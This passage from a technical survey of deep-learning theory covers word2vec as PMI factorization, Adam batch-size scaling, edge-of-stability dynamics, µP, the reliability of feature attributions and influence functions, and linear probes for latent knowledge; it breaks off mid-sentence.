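The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists had used since 1990 to measure how strongly two words are associated. Suppose two words would be neighbours twice by chance but are actually neighbours 20 times. Their PMI is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. With $k = 5$ there are 10 fake pairs to 20 real ones, so the best value of $w \cdot c$ is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Word2vec therefore approximately factorizes a huge table of PMI scores, shifted down by $\log k$, into two much narrower tables of vectors. The equation holds exactly only if the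 vectors have enough dimensions for every product to vary independently, which they never do in practice.

People already knew that word2vec worked and that PMI measured word similarity well. The new prediction was that the shifted table should work in place of word2vec, without any neural training. Levy and Goldberg tested this on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, using the shifted table with its negative entries set to zero. They also tested a version compressed to 1,000 numbers per word by the standard method, which minimises squared error. The table below gives each method's score at its best $k$. The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings.

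| Method | Similarity (WordSim353) | Similarity (MEN) | Mixed analogies | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.666 | 0.716 | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| Shifted PMI table | 0.687 | 0.721 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| Compressed table | 0.691 | 0.735 | 56.7% | 44.8% |

The prediction held for similarity but failed for grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". The uncompressed table came within 0.0001 percent of the best possible value of word2vec's objective, while word2vec with 1,000 numbers per word missed it by 6 to 7 percent. So a better score on the objective doesn't always give better vectors. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec benefited from giving frequent pairs more weight, whereas standard compression weights every table entry equally.

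### Which vectors word2vec learns

The 2014 equation leaves open which short vectors training will settle on when it can't match the whole table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced the loss with a simpler polynomial that matches it when the products are near zero, weighted all pairs equally, and gave each word a single vector. Training then amounts to a least squares fit of the products to the matrix

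$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i P_j$ is how often they would by chance. A pair that is ten times as common as chance gets $9/5.5 \approx 1.64$. A pair that never occurs gets $-2$, whereas its PMI is minus infinity. Karkada and colleagues blame those infinities for the poor results of compressing PMI directly, because a least squares fit spends most of its effort on pairs that hardly ever occur.

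They also solved for the whole course of training. If the vectors start out tiny, the model learns the eigenvectors of $M$ (its independent patterns) one at a time, strongest first. A pattern of strength $\lambda$ grows along an S-shaped curve over a time of about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\lambda/s^2)$, where $s^2$ is its starting size. With $s^2 = 0.0001$, a pattern of strength 2 takes about 5 units of time and one of strength 1 takes about 9. The formula uses only word counts and training settings, with nothing fitted to trained vectors.

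The predicted curves closely matched the training of the simplified model on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, even though the run used random batches and larger starting vectors than the theory assumes. Word2vec's own training was similar, with some mixing between patterns. In both models, the three strongest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography.

On a standard analogy test, word2vec answered 68.0 percent of the questions correctly and the simplified model 65.1 percent. Factorizing $M$ without gradient descent gave 66.3 percent. Factorizing PMI gave 8.4 percent, or 50.6 percent with negative entries set to zero. This is a strong replacement test, because a table of counts and some linear algebra reproduced nearly all of word2vec's performance. The models were small, with 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word, and part of the argument about random starting vectors isn't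 yet rigorous.

By contrast, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a model built to explain four facts about analogies that researchers had already observed. One is that the king–queen analogy holds even if every pair of words illustrating the same relation is deleted from the text. Explaining all four with one model is better than explaining each separately, but it is not prediction, because the facts were already known.

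### Adam and the square root of the batch size

When engineers spread training over more machines, they usually increase the batch size and then have to change the learning rate too. For SGD, they found by experiment that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. In an early analysis, theorists wrongly concluded that it should grow only with the square root of the batch size. A later analysis modelled training as a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion with random jolts, and produced the proportional rule that engineers already used.

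In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), Malladi, Lyu and colleagues derived a square-root rule for Adam and RMSProp. Other researchers had already found the square root by experiment for LAMB, a variant of Adam, and had proposed it for Adam using an analysis that applied only near convergence. Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to all of training and worked out how Adam's other settings should change.

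In outline, suppose a parameter's true gradient is $g$ and each batch adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$ for batch size $B$. If the noise is much larger than $g$, Adam's average of squared gradients is close to $\sigma^2$, so each step is about $\eta/\sigma$ times the measured gradient. After $n$ steps, the parameter has moved by

$$\frac{n\,\eta\,g}{\sigma} \text{ on average, with random variation of variance } n\,\eta^2.$$

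Multiplying the batch size by 4 halves $\sigma$. Doubling the learning rate and taking a quarter as many steps then leaves both quantities unchanged, since $\frac{1}{4} \times 2 \times 2 = 1$ and $\frac{1}{4} \times 2^2 = 1$. The number of training examples processed also stays the same.

The full rule for a batch $\kappa$ times larger multiplies $\eta$ by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, divides $\epsilon$ by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, and replaces each $\beta$ with $1 - \kappa(1-\beta)$. With $\kappa = 4$, Adam's default settings of $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ become 0.002, 0.6 and 0.996. The lower values of $\beta$ make the running averages cover about the same number of examples as before. Starting from the default settings, the rule can't be used to make the batch more than ten times larger, because $\beta_1$ would become negative.

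Malladi and colleagues tested the rule on two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, with batch sizes from 256 to 8,192. Accuracy at the two ends of this range differed by at most 3 percent. In larger tests, accuracy on ImageNet differed by at most 1.5 percent, and the perplexity of language models (a measure of how poorly they predict text) by at most 0.5. A difference of 3 percent is noticeable on CIFAR-10, so the rule is a good approximation over this 32-fold range but not exact.

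They also checked the equation behind the rule. Simulating it directly would take too much computation, so they amplified the gradient noise by a factor of up to 8, shrank the learning rate by the same factor and took correspondingly more steps. These changes bring training closer to the continuous equation. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy and gradient size changed over training almost as they did in ordinary training.

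The derivation also requires the noise to be much larger than the true gradient, so the rule should fail when it isn't. Malladi and colleagues proved that no such equation exists when the noise is much smaller than the gradient. The earlier calculation for sign descent shows a similar limit. The average sign grew tenfold when the batch size rose from 1 to 100, as a square-root rule requires, but only about 8.5-fold when it rose from 100 to 10,000.

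Later theorists have been more cautious about deriving rules this way. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that a rule derived only from the equation may be wrong in general, and proposes preserving something practitioners care about instead, such as the loss that training eventually reaches. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a range of possible scaling rules and singles out one end as relevant to experiments because it agrees with the square-root rule. So the square-root rule evidently doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Theorists also have to decide what should stay constant, and that is easier to decide well after seeing which rule works.

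### The edge of stability

Textbook theory limits how large the learning rate $\eta$ can be in gradient descent. On a bowl-shaped loss $\frac{1}{2}Sx^2$ with curvature $S$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta S$. If $S$ is above $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so $x$ jumps from one side of the bowl to the other and gets further from the bottom each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, and at a curvature of 210 each step multiplies $x$ by $-1.1$. Theorists therefore usually assumed that the curvature stays below the threshold when training works.

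*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that when networks train on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction, rises to a threshold of $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from one step to the next but falls in the long run. Lowering the learning rate partway through training raises the threshold, and the sharpness then rises again until it reaches the new threshold. This is good evidence that the learning rate controls the sharpness.

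Why doesn't training blow up? In 2023, Alex Damian and others traced the answer to a term that textbook analyses leave out. Suppose the parameters are a distance $x$ from their average position $\bar{w}$, along the steepest direction $u$. The gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar{w}) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S.$$

The middle term makes the parameters jump from side to side. The last term, where $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the sharpness, pushes them towards flatter regions, more strongly as the jumps grow. The sharpness then drops below the threshold and the jumps shrink.

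Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a prediction of where training goes. Tracking every jump is hopeless when several directions are unstable at once, because the motion is often chaotic. They averaged over the jumps instead. Since $x$ keeps changing sign, the middle term averages to zero, but $x^2$ doesn't, which leaves

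$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\lVert \nabla S\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the jumps. Its formula comes from requiring the sharpness to stay at exactly $2/\eta$, so that the push towards flatter regions cancels training's tendency to increase the sharpness. The resulting smooth path is called a central flow. A more general version handles any number of unstable directions.

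Cohen and colleagues built the equation using the known fact that sharpness levels off at $2/\eta$, so that can't count as a successful prediction. But the equation also predicts the size of the jumps and the path of all the network's parameters, and neither was an input. In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached $2/\eta$ at about step 2,900. From then on, the predicted $\sigma^2$ matched the measured size of the jumps. The real parameters stayed close to the central flow but moved further and further from ordinary gradient flow, which follows the slope of the loss without the extra term.

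Central flows also predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks trained with RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The equations suggest that RMSProp adjusts its step sizes to the local curvature and that its oscillations also push it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. This second effect might contribute to Adam's advantage over SGD, but correctly predicting RMSProp's path doesn't show that it does.

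This is some of the most demanding evidence for any theory of training, because an equation with no fitted constants had to match the path of a whole network over thousands of steps. However, the theory covers only training on the full dataset at every step, which nobody does with large models. Its derivation is informal, and it doesn't explain why sharpness rises. Its success also reveals a limit of the SDE models behind the square-root rule. Cohen and colleagues point out that without batch noise, these models turn into ordinary gradient flow, which becomes inaccurate at the edge of stability. The models therefore can't be accurate for every combination of settings.

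### µP, where the theory came first

Maximal update parametrization (µP), the rule for carrying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one, came from theory rather than being justified by it later. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks found only two kinds of sensible scaling rule. One kind leaves the network's internal features at their random starting values, so only the output changes. The theorists chose the other kind, µP, because useful networks learn features.

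A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step. A hidden unit with $n$ inputs sums $n$ products of weights and inputs. If the weight changes line up with the inputs, one step changes the unit's output in proportion to $n\eta$. Doubling the width therefore doubles the change in output unless the learning rate is halved.

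As predicted, the best learning rate carried over to wider networks in the transformer experiments described earlier. Trying 20 learning rates on a large model takes 20 full training runs, but trying them on a narrower model that needs a hundredth of the computation takes only as much as a fifth of one full run.

Successful transfer doesn't prove that the infinite-width argument explains it. If the changes in the weights didn't line up with the inputs, they would partly cancel, their effect would grow only as $\sqrt{n}$, and the right correction would be smaller. Simon and colleagues cite several studies that try to explain why transfer works at ordinary widths. The studies found that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as it gets wider and roughly determine the best settings.

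Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, could also produce some of the transfer. Suppose each step has length $u$ and is roughly perpendicular to the current weights, so that it adds $u^2$ to their squared length. Decay of strength $\lambda$ removes a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{u}{\lVert w\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, each step eventually changes the weights by about 1.4 percent of their length, however wide the layer is. So if engineers keep $\eta\lambda$ constant as they widen a network, weight decay will hold the relative step size constant late in training, however they scale $\eta$ with width. An experiment has to vary the width rule and the weight decay separately to measure how much of the transfer is due to µP.

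### Simon's case for a predictive theory

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics. They point to five kinds of progress: simplified models with exact solutions, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, rules for hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. Several of them worked on the results described here, including Karkada and Simon on word2vec and Cohen on central flows, so they aren't neutral judges. However, other researchers can check the experiments for themselves.

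They want the theory to start from first principles, make precise mathematical claims and predict measurements. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights together, and be simple enough to give insight. It should also help engineers, for example by reducing hyperparameter tuning, and be clear about where it stops working. Central flows predict measurements well and have clearly stated limits, but they haven't yet replaced much tuning. µP is more useful to engineers, though less complete as an explanation.

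One objection is that people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are fairly recent, that experiments on them are fast and inexpensive, and that many more researchers from other fields have joined the search. Another objection is that language models are too complicated. They reply that theories of small parts can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole, as µP already is. Others say the field mainly needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that it needs one, but say it also needs a theory of how networks learn from data. Word2vec supports this view, because its solution depends on both the word counts and how gradient descent fits them.

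The programme still has much to explain, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge in their list of open problems. Researchers can measure how a model's loss falls as the model gets larger, but they can't yet calculate the rate in advance for realistic networks and data. It is also still unclear why some optimizers work better than others.

They also consider the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think human experts are more likely to stay involved, working with AI systems, than AI is to suddenly solve the problem alone. Forecasts about AI's abilities tend to become outdated quickly, but the second reply doesn't depend on one. To oversee AI systems, people will need a theory they can understand themselves, whoever finds it.

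## When can feature attributions and influence scores be trusted?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. If a network labels a photograph "tabby cat", an attribution method scores every pixel, and a program displays the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. Influence functions score the training examples instead, by how much each one affected the output. (Other tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, look for what a model represents internally.)

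Bad attribution methods are harder to notice than bad optimizers, which leave the loss high. As Oh points out, researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare an attribution method's output with. A derivation is therefore especially useful here, but only if it concerns the quantity people want the method to measure.

### Guided backpropagation

The simplest way to score a pixel is to use the gradient, which is how fast the score for "tabby cat" would change if the pixel got slightly brighter. A program computes it by working back from the output through the layers. The resulting maps look noisy. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the gradient passes through units that compute $\max(0, z)$. The ordinary calculation passes the gradient back if the unit was active and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative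 gradients, because they come from neurons that lower the activation being explained. The main evidence for the method was that its pictures were much sharper.

The result of guided backpropagation is no longer a gradient. Suppose two hidden units both compute $\max(0, x)$, and the output is 3 times the first minus 5 times the second. If $x = 1$, raising $x$ lowers the output at a rate of 2. Guided backpropagation discards the $-5$ and gives $x$ a score of $+3$.

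*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several attribution methods by replacing a trained image network's parameters with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as this happens. The plain gradient's map did, but the guided backpropagation map stayed the same even when the whole network was random. In a second test, networks were trained on digits with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still gave most of each digit a positive score. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

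Part of the first result came from a bug in Adebayo's code, which kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but in their own tests the map still didn't change when they randomized the last layer, which makes the final decision. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also objected that the choice of task can confound the comparison. On specially designed tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well in modified versions of the test.

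Passing such a test doesn't prove much either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

### Why the pictures looked so good

Five months before Adebayo's paper, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the sharp pictures in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a simple random network, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

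Their network has one convolutional layer, which applies many small random filters to every patch of the image. For a given patch, guided backpropagation adds up only the filters that responded positively to it and have a positive output weight. The average of many such filters points in the same direction as the patch. For a two-pixel patch $(1, 0)$ and filters with standard Gaussian entries, the average is about $(0.8, 0)$. Adding up the filters therefore recovers the patch, and adding up the patches recovers the image. The true gradient also includes filters with negative output weights, which are as common as those with positive weights, so the filters cancel out and leave noise.

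Nie and colleagues tested consequences of this account. Recovering a larger patch takes more filters, so the method should fail in a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input. A random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units. By the same theory, DeconvNet, an older method that blocks negative gradients but doesn't take into account which units were active, should produce noise in a random network unless the network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. Adding such a layer did turn the noise into a recognisable image. Other researchers had already suspected that max-pooling was responsible, so this prediction was only partly new.

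The argument is looser for trained networks, whose filters aren't random. Nie and colleagues argued that trained filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, but do so in nearly the same way for every class. To test this, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Sixt pointed out an error in the original proof of their main theorem, but the experiments didn't depend on the proof.

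Sixt and colleagues then found the same weakness in a whole family of methods that modify the backward calculation. One common rule shares out each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Going back one layer then means multiplying the list of scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose the explanation for "cat" starts as $(1, 0)$, the explanation for "dog" starts as $(0, 1)$, and every layer multiplies them by

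$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one layer, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$. After five, they are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the two maps look almost the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices sends every starting vector in almost the same direction. Since programs rescale the maps before displaying them, the later layers have almost no influence on the picture.

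For the methods with this problem, the maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class were nearly identical on 200 ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that avoided the problem, and it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. According to the theory, DeepLIFT should fail too without this interaction. Sixt and colleagues tested this prediction by removing the interaction, and DeepLIFT did fail. The matrix theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, but *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives an account that does, with milder assumptions.

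Some of the failed methods were supported by a derivation. Layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution were both motivated by a theory called Deep Taylor Decomposition, and the method derived directly from that theory also failed. Deriving how each layer should distribute its scores evidently didn't guarantee that the final map would depend on the network's decision.

Anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another should therefore check whether the map would change if the network had chosen differently. The map may not need to change for some purposes, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Researchers have used one of these methods to do this, and Sixt and colleagues accept that low-level local features may be enough for that task.

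### Integrated gradients and SHAP

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) started from a list of requirements for an attribution method rather than from a procedure that gave attractive pictures. They did so because they had found the usual tests ambiguous. If blanking out the highest-scoring pixels lowers the network's confidence, the reason may be that those pixels were important or that the network was never trained on images with missing pixels.

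Their scores compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. $F$ is the network's output.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If $x$ and $x'$ differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score isn't zero |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that never affects the output scores zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores |
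| Completeness | The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values, and equal baseline values, get equal scores |

The plain gradient breaks the first axiom. If $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, satisfies all six. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

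$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

Economists had already studied the same mathematics as a way to divide a project's cost among its users. One of their theorems implies that only methods that integrate the gradient along some path satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, completeness and linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such results still involve assumptions, because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

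Averaging over several paths gives other methods that satisfy the same axioms. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, belongs to this family. It uses the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time in a random order. A feature's score is the average change in the model's expected output when its turn comes:

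$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\Big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\Big].$$

In this formula, $F$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. Lundberg and Lee showed that the formula gives the only additive scores with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores, plus the expected output before any features are known, add up to the actual output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its score doesn't fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this uniqueness result.

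Two sets of reasonable axioms can lead to different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, so its output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients credits the whole increase to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because whichever number is changed from 0 last raises the output. They admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. A theorist who picks different axioms gets a different "unique" method, so the axioms work like the free choices that Worrall warned about.

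Integrated gradients did better than guided backpropagation in Adebayo's tests, but its pictures still weren't safe to judge by eye. Randomizing the network's top layers scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, yet the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible. The formula multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline the image itself remains visible in the scores. Sixt and colleagues also cite a test by Hooker and others, who removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network. Integrated gradients did worse in this test than removing pixels at random.

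### A positive score for a harmful increase

A model with one input is enough to show how people misread these scores. Let $f(x) = x(2 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.5. The slope is $2 - 2x$, so integrated gradients gives

$$1.5\int_0^1 (2 - 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

This is correct, because $f(1.5) - f(0) = 0.75$. SHAP with the same baseline gives the same score. But the slope at 1.5 is $-1$, so raising $x$ would lower the output. The output rises until $x = 1$ and then falls, and the positive score only means the output is still higher than at the baseline. At $x = 2$, the score is zero, even though the output is falling at a rate of 2.

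In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. They prove that such inferences are unsafe for every attribution method that is complete and satisfies a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

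Suppose a user has some rule for guessing, from a feature's score, whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Let $a$ be the rule's success rate on the rising model where it does worst, and $b$ its success rate on the falling model where it does worst. The theorem states that

$$a + b \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves this, with $a = b = 0.5$. The proof relies on a flexible model being able to behave in any way near the input and still receive any score, because the score also depends on its behaviour far from the input. In the example, changing $f$ only near the baseline so that $f(0) = 2.75$ would make the score at 1.5 equal to $0.75 - 2.75 = -2$, even though $f$ would be unchanged near 1.5. The theorem therefore needs a model class flexible enough to allow such changes, which neural networks easily are, and a baseline that can lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

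This result covers the worst case, and training might never produce the models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the score had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved single features by up to 10 percent of their range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

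The theorem leaves several uses intact. If the model is linear, the scores show how it responds to changes. For a small enough change to the input of any smooth model, the plain gradient is reliable. For larger changes, a user can change the input and run the model again, although this can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of the models that are sensitive to a group of ten pixels, without false alarms. The scores are also still a legitimate way to divide a total. An insurer might want to split the difference between one customer's premium and a baseline premium among the customer's characteristics, and completeness guarantees that the parts add up to that difference. Whether the scores can be trusted therefore depends partly on whether the task is to divide an existing difference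 or to predict what a change would do.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

A feature attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead readers about the phenomenon being modeled. Suppose a sensor reading $x_1$ equals a disease signal plus electrical noise, and a second sensor records only the noise, $x_2$. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$. The second sensor has no statistical connection with the disease, but it gets a nonzero score because the model uses it to cancel the noise. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, integrated gradients and many similar methods give importance to suppressors. A developer debugging the model would want this, but it would mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease. Oh distinguishes these two aims as model understanding and phenomenon understanding.

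Scores can also change when someone retrains the model. *Signal or noise* trained networks to classify heart recordings, changing only the random seed. All of them were accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52, which makes the maps a weak basis for discovering which part of a heartbeat matters. This result is consistent with the axiom of implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. Equally accurate networks can give different outputs.

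If two features carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely on the first and another on the second, so a feature ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in the proof-checking language Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A scientist who needs stable results has to give up faithfulness or completeness, for example by allowing ties.

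### Influence functions

The most reliable way to find out how a training example affected a model is to remove the example and train again. Doing this for every example would usually take far too much computation, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate, and Koh and Liang applied them to machine learning in 2017.

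Suppose training has reached parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss, so the gradient there is zero. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves by some $\Delta\theta$, and the gradient must be zero at the new minimum too. If $H$ is the Hessian, this means that, approximately,

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

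The effect on the loss for a test example follows from multiplying by that example's gradient. Per unit of extra weight, it is

$$-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta),$$

which is the form that *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt* (2024) gives. Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

The shortcut works well on simple problems. For example, if a model fits a single number to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by least squares, the best fit is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers it to 2, a change of $-2$. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the last example is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts a change of $-6/4 = -1.5$. In this model, the predicted change is always $(n-1)/n$ times the true one, so with 1,000 examples the error is only 0.1%.

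Deep networks break nearly every assumption in this derivation. Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. The Hessian may have no inverse, because some changes to the parameters don't affect the loss. For example, without weight decay, rescaling the weights before a batch normalization layer leaves the loss unchanged.

A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every curvature before inverting. The scores can then depend heavily on $\lambda$. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, the inverse is about 99 if $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 909 if $\lambda = 0.001$. The damped formula also gives the best new parameters for a different loss, one with an extra penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$, for moving away from the old parameters. It therefore describes a model adjusted after the example is removed but kept close to its old parameters,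 while most users have in mind a model trained from scratch without the example.

Training from scratch gives a different result each time, because each run starts from different random parameters and sees the examples in a different order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs, and that removing a certain example changes the average loss by 0.0001. It would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to make the random error as small as the effect. Comparing the influence score with one retrained network would therefore be a very weak test of the score.

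*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes this randomness in the definition of attribution. The goal is to predict how the distribution of a model's outputs, over many possible training runs, depends on the data. Under this definition, a training example can matter without changing the average output. Suppose every run gives an answer a probability of 0.5 without the example, but with it, half of the runs give 0.3 and half give 0.7. The average is still 0.5, but the result of any one run is much less predictable.

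Influence functions can be derived from this framework as a limit of unrolled differentiation, a method that follows a small change in an example's weight through every step of training. The derivation doesn't require a convex loss. It came after people were already using influence functions on deep networks that the original argument didn't cover. It gives the scores a better foundation, but experiments are needed to show how closely ordinary training approaches the limit.

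The new foundation also supports a different use, deciding which documents to leave out of the next model's training data. A developer making that decision needs to know the distribution of results across training runs, because the next run will be a new random draw. An investigator who wants to know why one released model gave a harmful answer needs to know about the single run that produced it, which an average over other runs may not describe. Someone searching for mislabelled examples needs less than either, because a person can check the highest-scoring examples by hand and ignore the false alarms.

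## Do derivations support the tools used inside language models?

Researchers use another group of interpretability tools to find which concepts a language model represents in its activations, and sometimes to change them. Theorists have since argued for and against several of these tools, and the arguments against them have been more conclusive.

### Concepts as directions

In a transformer, each token has a vector of activations that passes from layer to layer along the skip connections. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Researchers first looked for concepts in single entries, or neurons. Many now assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which can combine many neurons. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $x$ is the activation vector, then $d \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $d$ and should be higher when the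 concept is present. For $x = (3, 1)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, $d \cdot x$ is 2.6.

If the hypothesis is right, a linear probe can detect a concept by computing $\sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and adding a multiple of $d$ to $x$ can strengthen the concept. Word2vec gives the hypothesis some support, because the vector for king − man + woman is close to the vector for queen. But the hypothesis doesn't provide a way to find the right direction.

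### Looking for truth without labels

A language model can output a false statement even when its activations contain the correct answer, for example because it learned to imitate common misconceptions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find the correct answer without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first text's activation and the average "No" activation from the second's, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising the average of

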